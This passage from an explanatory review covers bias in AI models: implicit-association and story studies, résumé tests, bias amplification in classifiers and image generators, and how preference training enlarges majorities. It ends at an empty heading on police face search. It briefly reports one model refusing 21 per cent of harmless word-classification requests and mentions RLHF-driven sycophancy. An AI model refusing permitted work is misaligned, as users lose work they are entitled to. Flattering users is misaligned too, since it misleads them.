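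Lee and Lai gave models a list of men's and women's names and words about careers and families. They told the model always to put men with careers and women with families, or always to do the reverse, and then gave it a name such as Steve to classify. Because the instruction determined the right answer in both conditions, only the amount of reasoning could show a bias. They ran ten such tests on five models. Four of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 8B, used more tokens in most of the tests when the pairing went against the stereotype. For o3-mini, the average difference was 53 per cent.

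The model also used extra reasoning when the instruction paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Extra reasoning therefore suggests that a pairing is unusual in text, whether or not it involves people. It does not show that the model gave a worse answer.

The fifth model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behaved like the others with flowers and insects, but on all six tests about race and gender it used more tokens for the stereotyped pairing. It also refused 21 per cent of requests, and 84 per cent of its refusals involved stereotyped pairings. By contrast, o3-mini refused 6 per cent of requests, and 85 per cent of its refusals involved unstereotyped pairings. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main comparison because refusals tend to be long.

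Lee and Lai leave open why Claude used more tokens for stereotyped pairings than for unstereotyped ones. Safety training is an obvious explanation, since bias was a topic in 88 per cent of Claude's reasoning, compared with less than 4 per cent for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. But recognising the test cannot by itself account for the extra tokens, because Claude mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name nearly three times as often with unstereotyped pairings.

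Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning changes models' answers on the word-pairing test from Bai and colleagues. They ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, both with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning lowered the score by more than two-thirds in the GPT and Claude families but made no significant difference in Gemini or Llama. The comparison is most direct for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because testers can turn reasoning on and off in the same model. The other two lack this setting, so the researchers compared two different GPT models, GPT-4.1 and o3, and asked Llama 3.3 to think step by step. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language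 models*, also found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce bias when they tested ten models on medical topics.

Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no similar reduction. Among the social topics, the largest fall was for race and guilt, with almost none for skin-tone words such as "dark" and "light", which have many uses unrelated to people. This suggests that reasoning helps when a model detects a stereotype that its developers trained it to avoid.

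The findings on reasoning are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Lee and Lai fixed the answer and measured how many tokens the model took to reach it, while Apsel and Jones left the answer open and recorded which one the model gave. A model can need fewer steps to produce a stereotyped pairing and still produce a more even one if it takes the extra steps. However, the two studies used different versions of GPT and Claude, so confirming this explanation would require both measurements on the same model.

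### Stereotypes in stories

People more often ask an assistant to write something than to pair words. One story about a male carpenter is not evidence of a stereotype, so researchers look for patterns across many stories. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 attributes, such as a religion or a level of education, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. These combinations produced 2,844 stories per model in each language. Three language models then read each story and recorded what else it revealed about the character.

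Le Jeune and colleagues measured each association by its lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(b, given a) / P(b).

If 5 per cent of all characters work in the arts but 20 per cent of the non-binary ones do, the lift is 4. The researchers kept associations that had a lift of at least 2 and were statistically significant, which left 1,580. They asked 247 people in the UK to rate these associations, and about eight people rated each one. They counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 on a five-point scale.

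Every model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, along with about 200 that the raters did not consider harmful. All 23 models linked non-binary people with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish people with finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, so few of them can be accidents of one company's training. More capable models did no better. Some of the models tested were recent ones that answer nearly every question correctly on BBQ, the benchmark that GPT-4 passed.

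About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. The link between living in the countryside and being illiterate, for example, appeared almost only in languages that the models tended to connect with developing countries. A company that tests its assistant only in English will miss many of the stereotypes that users see in other languages.

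The counts have limitations. A lift of 2 can mean a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, which few readers would notice. Lift also compares a model's stories only with one another, so it cannot detect a group missing from nearly all of them. The raters all lived in the UK, although they judged associations from stories in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese.

*Neutrality Bites* (2026), a University of Washington study of animal stories, reports that AI models rarely make the animals female. The researchers had six models continue a story in which an animal says that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) lists the animals as bears, birds, cats, dogs, mice, pigs and rabbits. Of 23,800 stories, 57 per cent left the animal's sex open, 9,673 made it male and 513 made it female. Of the animals given a sex, 95 per cent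 were male. Even cats were female in only 7 per cent of stories.

GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65 per cent of its stories, compared with 40 per cent when people completed similar prompts. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 did so in only 12 per cent, mostly because it repeated the animal's name or wrote "it". Melanie Walsh, the senior author, told UW News that companies may be using neutral language to avoid gender bias, and have almost erased female animals as a result. Outsiders cannot check this for the proprietary models, but Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers could look for the cause there.

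### Results that point the other way

The same model family gives the opposite impression when it writes about people at work. Gadhia and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B made workers women more often than US labour statistics would predict, and that the odds rose further with each stage of post-training. Because Olmo 3 wrote about too few female animals but too many female scientists, it has no single level of gender bias that one test could measure.

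Post-training cannot have started the tendency to overestimate the share of women, because the pretrained model already did so for most jobs. This weakens the case for over-correction, a common explanation for such results, in which developers train a model to avoid one stereotype and it overshoots. A change of prompt weakens it further. The pretrained model could not yet follow instructions and so received a different prompt, which means some of the jump after the first stage of post-training may come from the new wording. The later stages all used the same prompt, but their estimated effects have wide, overlapping margins of error. There is good evidence that post-training as a whole raised the share of women, but weaker evidence that each stage did so separately.

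Gadhia and colleagues also had the models write stories about people whose sex was stated in the prompt. Post-training made the stories about men more varied, by 0.7 to 1 standard deviations depending on the stage. For women, the gain was 0.27 after the first stage and no longer significant after the later ones. A model can therefore write about women more often but still write less varied stories about them.

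Models have also favoured women in some respects when given identical résumés. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put different names on 120 real résumés and asked seven models whether they would hire the person, how qualified the person was and what salary to offer. They indicated sex with a typical first name or with pronouns after a neutral name. Across the models, women were 14 per cent more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and were usually rated as more qualified.

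Most of the models, though not GPT-4 or Gemini, nevertheless offered women less money. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, but Mistral's reached 11 cents in consulting. The experiments come from a 2024 thesis and used models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so they are not evidence about current assistants. They do show that a model can favour women on one question about a job and men on another, so an auditor who had asked only about hiring would have missed the lower pay.

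Gerszberg and colleagues suggest over-compensation as one possible reason for the preference for women, but they did not test this. The preference is bias whatever its cause. A man who loses a job to a woman with an identical résumé because of his first name is treated unequally, just as a woman would be in the reverse case.

### Whether word pairs predict decisions

Pairing "Julia" with "wedding" harms nobody by itself, so critics can reasonably ask whether a word-pairing test predicts anything important. Bai and colleagues examined this by having GPT-4 do a word-pairing task and then a decision task in the same prompt. Each one-point increase in the word-pairing score, which is the difference between an even pairing and a fully stereotyped one, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If GPT-4 made discriminatory decisions half the time after an even pairing, it would make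 them about 73 per cent of the time after a fully stereotyped one. The pairings predicted decisions better than associations measured in OpenAI's word embeddings did.

However, the design makes a link between the word lists and the decisions more likely. GPT-4 still had its own word list in context when it made the decision, so it may have continued the pattern. The decisions also closely resembled the word lists. For example, a list that included wedding and office words was paired with a choice about who should lead a workshop on weddings. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance may limit how well the result applies to real decisions. Jia and colleagues found a similar link in medical decisions, which extends the result to more models and a more serious setting, but they used the same methods.

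The word-pair results did not predict the results of the résumé tests, which are a harder check. Bai and colleagues and Gerszberg and colleagues both tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Models generally preferred women in the résumé tests, even though the word-pair tests, where models associated men with careers and women with the home, would suggest a preference for men. Word pairs may be better at predicting which tasks people are assigned than whether they are hired.

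A high word-pairing score is a reason to look more closely at a topic, as Bai and colleagues recommend. It cannot replace a test of the system's decisions with the questions, documents and language it will handle in use. Developers also should not aim for a score of zero regardless of the side effects. Bai and colleagues point out that a model without any of these word associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype in somebody else's writing.

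### What post-training changes

Post-training clearly changes explicit answers. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt implied the group only through dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. The two models may differ in other ways, so human feedback may not explain the whole improvement, but whatever caused it had little effect on the associations with dialect. Larger models showed less bias than smaller ones against the named group, but more against its dialect.

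Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Developers filter out openly racist text, and human raters reject openly racist answers, because they recognise the racism. Few people notice when a model judges a writer by dialect, so neither step corrects it. This fits the evidence from Olmo 2's pretraining checkpoints, since the model's scores on stereotyped sentences barely changed in post-training.

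If that explanation is right, models should handle the most familiar kinds of bias best. StereoTales offers some support for this. Le Jeune and colleagues asked the models to rate how harmful their own associations were, and the ratings broadly agreed with those of people (correlation 0.62). But the models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, and those about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful. Gender has long been a focus of fairness research. Education and income have received less attention, and Gadhia and colleagues found that a university degree made Olmo 3's portrayal of a person more favourable by about half a standard deviation, more than twice the difference between women and men in the pretrained model.

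Post-training can therefore remove an insulting answer, make a model refuse a stereotyped pairing or increase the number of women in its stories. It has much less effect on associations that nobody identified as a problem. Even a successful change can be partial, as it was for Olmo 3's stereotypes about who does which job.

Users can make up for some of this with instructions, but the wording matters. In StereoTales, forbidding stereotyped portrayals tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, whereas asking for diverse and inclusive characters worked no better than giving no instruction. For hiring, Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither asking for fair and unbiased evaluation nor asking for reasons consistently reduced the differences between men and women, and that asking for reasons made the models up to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone.

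## Predictions more skewed than the training data

A model that exactly reproduced the statistics of its training data would be only as biased as the data. Some models show bias amplification, meaning that their predictions link a group and a trait more strongly than the training data do. For example, a model might write "he" for every surgeon when most, but not all, of the surgeons in its training data are men. Preference training can have a similar effect on opinions, so that an assistant almost never gives a minority view.

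### A score for amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured amplification in models that describe photographs. One of the models learned from imSitu, a collection of pictures with labels for the activity, such as cooking, and for who is doing it. For an activity o and a group g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [sum of c(o, g′) over all groups g′],

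where c(o, g) is the number of pictures in which somebody from group g does activity o. The researchers calculated the score once from the training labels and once from the model's predictions on new pictures. A model amplifies bias if a group already has more than an even share of an activity in the training data, and a larger share still in the predictions.

Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16 per cent of the model's predictions. The score for women therefore rose from 0.67 to 0.84, an amplification of 17 percentage points.

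Amplification averaged 5.0 points across 212 activities. For a second model, which listed the objects in everyday photographs, it averaged 3.6 points. Only 46 per cent of the activities showed any amplification, but those already heavily skewed towards one sex tended to show more. Between the training data and the predictions, men's share of the people "serving" fell from 40 to 12 per cent, and their share of the people "tuning" something rose from 88 to 100 per cent.

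The comparison assumes that the new pictures contain the same mix of people as the training pictures. Zhao and colleagues could rely on this because both sets came from the same collection. The assumption is much less safe for image generators, whose output depends on what users type.

### Why the most accurate answer exaggerates

A model can amplify a skew in its training data without being faulty. If 70 per cent of pictured cooks are women and nothing else in the picture helps to identify the cook's sex, a model that always answers "woman" is right 70 per cent of the time. A model that answers "woman" at random for 70 per cent of the pictures is right only 58 per cent of the time. The more accurate model therefore labels 100 per cent of the cooks as women.

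A system's predictions can be more skewed than its training data even if its probabilities match the data. The exaggeration comes from the last step, when the system replaces a probability of 0.7 with the single most likely answer.

Most pictures contain some evidence of the cook's sex. If the model can identify the cook's sex in half of the pictures and predicts "woman" for the other half, 85 per cent of its predictions will be "woman". This is close to the figure Zhao and colleagues measured, although their model may have produced it in a different way.

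Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived how the effect depends on the strength of the evidence. They assumed that each measurement follows a bell curve within each class, with a different average for each class, and that the classifier makes the best possible use of the measurements. If 70 per cent of the people are women, their formula gives these results:

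| Distance between the averages for women and men | Share that the best classifier labels "woman" |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 71% |
| 2 standard deviations | 73% |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 96% |
| None | 100% |

The formula also roughly fits some real data. In a set of medical records on diabetes, 66 per cent of the people belonged to the larger class, but a simple classifier assigned 74 per cent of all the people to it. Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable because any correction would make the classifier less accurate. A developer can still decide that the correction is worth the extra errors, or let the system answer "person" when the evidence is poor.

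Zhao and colleagues corrected the predictions without retraining the model. They adjusted the predictions for a whole set of pictures together, aiming to keep the ratio of men to women in each activity within 5 points of the training ratio. Average amplification fell by 40.5 per cent for activities and 47.5 per cent for objects, with almost no loss in accuracy, and men's share of the cooks rose from 16 to 20 per cent. The method needs many pictures at once, since a single picture has no ratio. Because it corrects totals, it can also bring the share of men closer to the target by changing some labels that were already correct.

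Language models usually draw each word at random according to its probability, so a word with a probability of 70 per cent need not be chosen every time. But a user or developer can make likely words likelier by lowering a setting called the temperature. Each probability is raised to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, a split of 70 to 30 becomes 49 to 9, which gives the likelier word a probability of about 84 per cent.

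### Causes found by experiment

Models can also amplify bias when the best possible classifier would not. Leino and colleagues generated artificial data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong clue, but many weak clues all pointed towards just one of the two classes. In photographs, the weak clues might be background details that are each slightly more common in pictures of women.

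Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step, gave the weak clues too much weight when there were few training examples. Each error was small, but they all favoured the same class, so the model predicted that class too often. The skew shrank as the number of examples grew.

Because this skew is a mistake, removing it need not reduce accuracy. Leino and colleagues removed the weak clues that had too much influence. This eliminated 95 per cent of the skew in the predictions of a network that had learned to label photographs of faces as "attractive".

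In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) varied one possible cause of amplification at a time. They trained networks to sort small pictures of clothes, animals and other things into two classes, and inverted some of the pictures to create two groups. In one setting, they inverted 20 per cent of the pictures in one class and 80 per cent in the other. Inversion did not change what a picture showed, but a network could use it to help predict the class.

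The networks amplified the bias at every intermediate level, generally more when the data was more biased. The smallest and largest networks amplified it more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks have to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, while large ones can use group membership as extra evidence to make their answers more confident.

Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern but remained poor on the exceptions. It declined as they learned to recognise the contents of the pictures, then rose slightly towards the end. A developer who stops training early to save money may therefore get a more biased model.

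Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Networks trained on very little data also amplified less, probably because they had not learned the bias. Amplification was weakly linked to overconfidence, where a model is right less often than its probabilities imply. Among larger networks, the two rose together, but among small ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

Hall and colleagues then tested whether amplification depended on how hard the group was to recognise compared with the class. They blended two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group was hard to see, the networks' predictions were less biased than the data. Amplification appeared once the group was easier to see than the class, and it grew as the group became more visible. Amplification is therefore a particular risk when a system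 has to judge something subtle about people whose sex or skin tone is obvious.

These experiments had only two classes and two artificial groups, so the best network size or training time will differ elsewhere. Minimising amplification can also conflict with other aims, such as accuracy. In one experiment, the penalty on large parameters that minimised amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy. Hall and colleagues also point out that a model without amplification can still be unfair. If past decisions favoured one group, such a model would favour it to the same degree.

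### Tests on image generators and language models

Image generators often depict some occupations as far more male than they are. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to produce 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. Face-analysis software classified 76.4 per cent of the people pictured as men. Women are 48 per cent of scientists in the United States, but were between 1 and 18 per cent of the pictured scientists, depending on the version.

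Men's share of the pictures was 77.0 per cent in the oldest version, then 77.3, 81.0 and 70.1 per cent in the later ones. In a small comparison on five occupations, men's share was 68.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and 84.5 per cent for the Stable Diffusion models. All of these models are more than a year old, so the figures may not apply to the latest generators.

Much of the gap between pictures and workforce that Gupta and Brown call amplification is a general tilt towards men. Amplification would make a mostly female occupation look even more female, but 57.6 per cent of the pictures for ten such occupations showed men. Women are 92 per cent of hair stylists in the workforce but were only 31 per cent of them in one version's pictures. A model could have this tilt even if it did not exaggerate the differences between occupations.

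*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry across 75 professions. Men's share of the pictures exceeded their share of the global workforce by 8.5 percentage points on average. The excess was larger in stereotypically male professions than in stereotypically female ones.

Amplification is measured by comparing a model's output with its training data, so workforce statistics are the wrong baseline. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of research on bias in image generators, gives an example in which women made up 25 per cent of a generator's training set but about 10 per cent of the engineers it produced.

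Differences between prompts and training captions may explain much of such a gap. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion with its training data and at first found considerable amplification. However, the training captions often stated a person's sex, whereas the researchers' prompts did not. Accounting for such differences drastically reduced the amplification.

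Suppose, for example, that a training set has 100 pictures of engineers, 25 of them women. Fifteen of the women's pictures have the caption "female engineer", and all the other captions just use "engineer". Women are then 10 of the 85 people with the plain caption (12 per cent). A generator that produces 12 per cent women for the prompt "engineer" matches the pictures with the plain caption, even though it appears to have halved women's share. Users still see too few women, but the remedy would be to improve the captions rather than change the training method.

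For language models, *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared OLMo 7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with its own pretraining text. The pretrained model's proportions of women and men closely followed those in the text, but it under-represented women in every occupation, which is again a skew in one direction. The newer Olmo 3 skews towards women in the stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected, at least compared with workforce statistics. There is plenty of evidence that generators' output is skewed, but much less that they exaggerate each imbalance in their training data as Zhao's model did.

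### Amplified errors that nobody minds

An amplification score counts every exaggerated link the same way, whether or not it involves a stereotype. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* that this makes the score a poor guide to harm. They asked 80 people in the United States whether the 80 kinds of object in a standard image collection were stereotypically associated with women, men or neither. More than half of those asked saw a stereotype in 13 of the objects, such as handbags for women and trucks for men. Nobody saw one in 18 others, including keyboards, carrots and traffic lights.

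Earlier researchers had treated some of these objects as clear cases. Wang and colleagues cite the finding that a model wrongly detected cutlery more often in pictures of women, and keyboards and computer mice more often in pictures of men. Almost no participants associated these objects with either sex. By contrast, 12 of the 23 people asked about ovens associated them with women.

In later experiments, participants saw image-search results with different kinds of error. Errors that reinforced a stereotype upset people more than neutral errors did, and upset women more than men, but they had little immediate effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Some errors that violated stereotypes also upset people. For example, men were more upset when the system wrongly detected items such as cosmetics in pictures of men than in pictures of women.

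In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) found a similar mismatch in five image generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3. The usual bias measures only partly matched users' ratings.

The objection is sound as a criticism of using the score to measure harm, because the score counts an extra carrot as much as an extra oven. But people's reactions would be a poor replacement, because a developer who followed them would work hardest to keep cosmetics away from pictures of men, which would enforce a stereotype. Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that harm cannot be the only guide. They found little change in people's beliefs, but they tested only brief exposure, and they cite earlier research in which biased image searches changed people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation.

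### How preference training enlarges a majority

Preference training can exaggerate a majority among human raters, much as a classifier exaggerates a majority among the cooks in its training data. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived the size of this exaggeration in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

Suppose that a share p of the raters prefers answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. Developers first train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. Under the usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the scores reproduce the raters' votes as follows:

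p = e^r(A) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B)], so r(A) − r(B) = ln [p / (1 − p)].

The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores, while penalising it for moving away from the reference model, which is a copy from before preference training. If π is the probability of an answer from the new model and π_ref its probability from the reference model, training maximises the average of

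r − β × ln(π / π_ref)

over the new model's own answers. The average of ln(π / π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best possible result, shifting a little probability from A to B can bring no gain. This requires r − β × ln(π / π_ref) to have the same value for both answers. Setting the two values equal and rearranging gives

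π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

The probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. DPO does not use a separate reward model but has the same optimum.

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. An 80 per cent majority has odds of 4 to 1, which become about a million to one. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's answers divide as follows:

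| Raters who prefer A | Answer A at β = 1 | Answer A at β = 0.5 | Answer A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

When the reference model gives every output equal probability, this is the same calculation as lowering the temperature, and a β of 0.1 corresponds to a temperature of 0.1.

A majority view gains even more when the other views are split among several small minorities. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20 per cent education and training, 15 per cent a universal basic income and 10 per cent lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives each answer the same probability and β is 0.1, the version of their formula for several answers predicts that the model would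 choose the minimum wage in more than 99.99 per cent of its replies, so the other 45 per cent of people would almost never see their own view.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL penalty, but removing it would make the problem worse. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if only 51 per cent of raters prefer it. Giving the penalty a high weight, β, preserves variety but keeps the model close to the reference model's behaviour, and lowering β enough for the model to learn from the raters removes most of that variety.

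### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They agree that a low β causes it but concentrate on the reference model, which can distort the result even when β is 1.

Suppose again that 80 per cent of raters prefer A, and that β is 1. If the reference model gives A nine times as often as B, the trained model gives A 97 per cent of the time. If the reference model gives B nine times as often as A, the trained model gives A only 31 per cent of the time, so it gives the less popular answer more often. The trained model cannot give an answer that the reference model never gives, however many raters would have preferred it.

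Which distortion matters more depends on β. At β = 0.1, an 80 per cent majority multiplies the odds of its answer by about a million, enough to overcome a reference model that favours the other answer by 99 to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the same kind of training and shows that its effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, almost disappears when the base model is already confident in its own answer. The model would have to be extremely confident to withstand a million-fold change. If the reference model gave an answer one time in a billion, the trained model would still give it only about one time in a thousand.

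Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared the responses' probabilities. The reference models often gave one response nearly all of the combined probability, whereas the reward models' preferences were more even.

This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it seems. As Xiao and colleagues note, a long response tends to have a much lower probability than a short one, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Two responses can therefore express the same view and still differ enormously in probability. A test for missing opinions would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways a model can express each opinion.

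### What the derivation assumes

The formula describes the optimum of the training objective. It is not a measurement of any particular assistant, and it rests on several assumptions.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* how a single reward can fail to represent all the raters. Different raters want different things, and their combined preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Pooling preferences also hides whether a 20 per cent minority is the same people on every question or different people each time. A model that always follows the majority treats a minority much worse if it is always the same people.

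Another assumption is that training reaches its optimum. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the model closer to the reference model and preserves more variety. The actual share for an 80 per cent majority may therefore be well below 99.9999 per cent. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping can reduce the distortion but not eliminate it, because training still moves the model towards a biased target.

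The formula also assumes that the reward model matches the raters' votes. In practice, the model often fits its training comparisons too closely and exaggerates small differences. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β could then partly correct the exaggerated scores, so the formula would overstate the distortion.

The predicted direction is still plausible. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99 per cent. But post-training can also change a model's output for other reasons, so this result does not show how much of the concentration comes from β. For example, a change in how often a model writes about women does not necessarily come from a majority among the raters.

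### Separating variety from closeness

Slocum and colleagues propose to divide the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part, the entropy, rewards variety in the model's answers and has the weight α. The other, the cross-entropy, penalises answers that the reference model would find unlikely and has the weight β. The optimum then becomes

π(A) ∝ π_ref(A)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

In ordinary preference training, α equals β. If α is 1 and the reference model favours neither answer, the model gives the answer preferred by an 80 per cent majority 80 per cent of the time. If α is still 1, β is 0.1 and the reference model favours the majority's answer by 9 to 1, that share rises to only about 83 per cent.

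To test this, the researchers trained a version of Mistral 7B on a public set of human preferences. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the model trained with ordinary DPO often used the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. With α set to twice β, the stories varied more and remained readable. Raising the temperature of the ordinary model also added variety, but soon produced made-up words. The new method did better than raising the temperature in all nine comparisons of variety and quality, and better than every other sampling method in six.

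These gains fall short of proportional representation. The researchers set β at 0.1, so doubling α raised it only to 0.2. With an even reference model, the formula would still give an 80 per cent majority 99.9 per cent of the answers and a 55 per cent majority 73 per cent of them. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at much higher values of α, and that the best results lay between ordinary training and full proportionality.

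Xiao and colleagues' fix also uses entropy, but removes the reference model from the objective. In theory, the model's answers then match the reward model's preferences exactly, but the simplest version produced unnatural text, including one reply that repeated the word "thank" over and over. So they kept the ordinary penalty for responses to which the reference model assigned very low probability.

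This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29 per cent in Llama 2 7B and 41 per cent in OPT 1.3B. Llama's responses more than doubled in length and their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the better match did not make them more varied. The test also used the reward model as its standard, so if the reward model misrepresents the raters, a language model that matches it will too.

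### When disagreement is noise

A model should not preserve every disagreement among raters, because some disagreements come from errors. If 80 per cent of raters choose the correct solution to a sum and 20 per cent carelessly choose a wrong one, an assistant should not give the wrong solution a fifth of the time. In such cases, giving the majority answer more often than raters chose it cancels out individual errors, as a majority vote does.

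Slocum and colleagues accept this point. Raters disagree on 37 per cent of the comparisons in the preference data they used for Mistral, and other researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random noise. Their tests on mathematics also support the point. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely answer was usually right. On the hardest school problems, the more varied model did better because it tried more approaches. Its advantage was 10 per cent when each model had 128 attempts.

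Some random variation is worth keeping, though. Raters who don't care which of two synonyms a text uses will split almost evenly, but a chance majority of 55 per cent would lead the model to use the majority's word 88 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest this may be why words that ChatGPT favours have become much more common in academic papers.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes independent errors, which shrink as developers combine more votes, from shifts that affect many raters in the same direction. Averaging does not remove a shared shift, so the shift enters the reward model and changes the odds of the trained model's answers. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in real systems. But if a shared prejudice moved an even split to 55 per cent, training at a β of 0.1 could enlarge that majority just as it would a real one.

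The formula cannot distinguish these cases, because it contains only p, and p is 80 per cent whether the minority is careless or holds a different view. More votes of the same kind would not help. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that developers cannot identify different types of rater from comparisons between two answers, and would need rankings of at least three. Asking the same people twice would also help, since a careless mistake is less likely to recur than a settled opinion. Without such information, a developer has to decide by subject, and could reasonably favour the majority on arithmetic while preserving disagreement on the minimum wage.

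## How a high average score hides failures on small groups

Pooling test results can hide a model's errors on a small group, just as pooling raters' votes can hide a minority's opinions. A reported accuracy of 96 per cent is an average over everyone in the test, so the model may work equally well for all groups, or it may fail most members of a small one.

### The average as a weighted sum

If a test covers k groups, the overall accuracy A is

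A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ,

where w is a group's share of the test cases and a is the model's accuracy on that group. The shares add up to one.

Suppose 95 per cent of the cases in a test come from a large group and 5 per cent from a small one. If a model is right in 98 per cent of the large group's cases and 60 per cent of the small group's, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60, or 96.1 per cent.

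An overall accuracy of 96.1 per cent does not determine the accuracy for each group. The model is wrong in 3.9 per cent of all cases, and the small group makes up 5 per cent of all cases. If every error fell on the small group, its error rate would be 3.9 / 5, or 78 per cent. The small group's error rate could also be zero, with the large group's accuracy at 95.9 per cent.

If a large group makes up 95% of the test data and a small group the other 5%, one more point of accuracy for the large group raises the average by 0.95 points. The small group would have to gain 19 points to raise it as much. A developer who could raise accuracy by either one point for the large group or 15 points for the small group would therefore get a higher average by choosing the large group.

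That choice has the advantage of preventing more errors, 95 in 10,000 cases compared with 75 for the alternative. But it does not reduce the risk for members of the small group, who already face a 40 per cent risk of error, 20 times the risk in the large group. Training that minimises a mean loss favours the large group for the same reason.

### Gender Shades and intersecting groups

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) made this problem widely known with *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that label faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by sex and skin tone.

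IBM's program was right for 87.9 per cent of the faces, but its error rate was 0.3 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. Sorting the faces by one attribute at a time would have hidden much of this gap, because the error rate was about 20 per cent for all women and 22 per cent for all darker-skinned people. To see the full gap, a tester has to calculate results separately for intersecting groups, meaning those defined by two or more attributes, such as darker-skinned women.

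The overall score also depended on the mix of faces in the test. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the faces. If they had made up 5 per cent, and the other three groups had kept the same proportions relative to one another, the same program would have scored about 92.5 per cent. A company can therefore raise its score without improving its software if it tests the software on fewer of the people for whom it fails.

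These programs are long out of date, but a test of a recent face-search system that British police use showed the same problem, even though its overall score was far higher.

### The face search on the Police National Database

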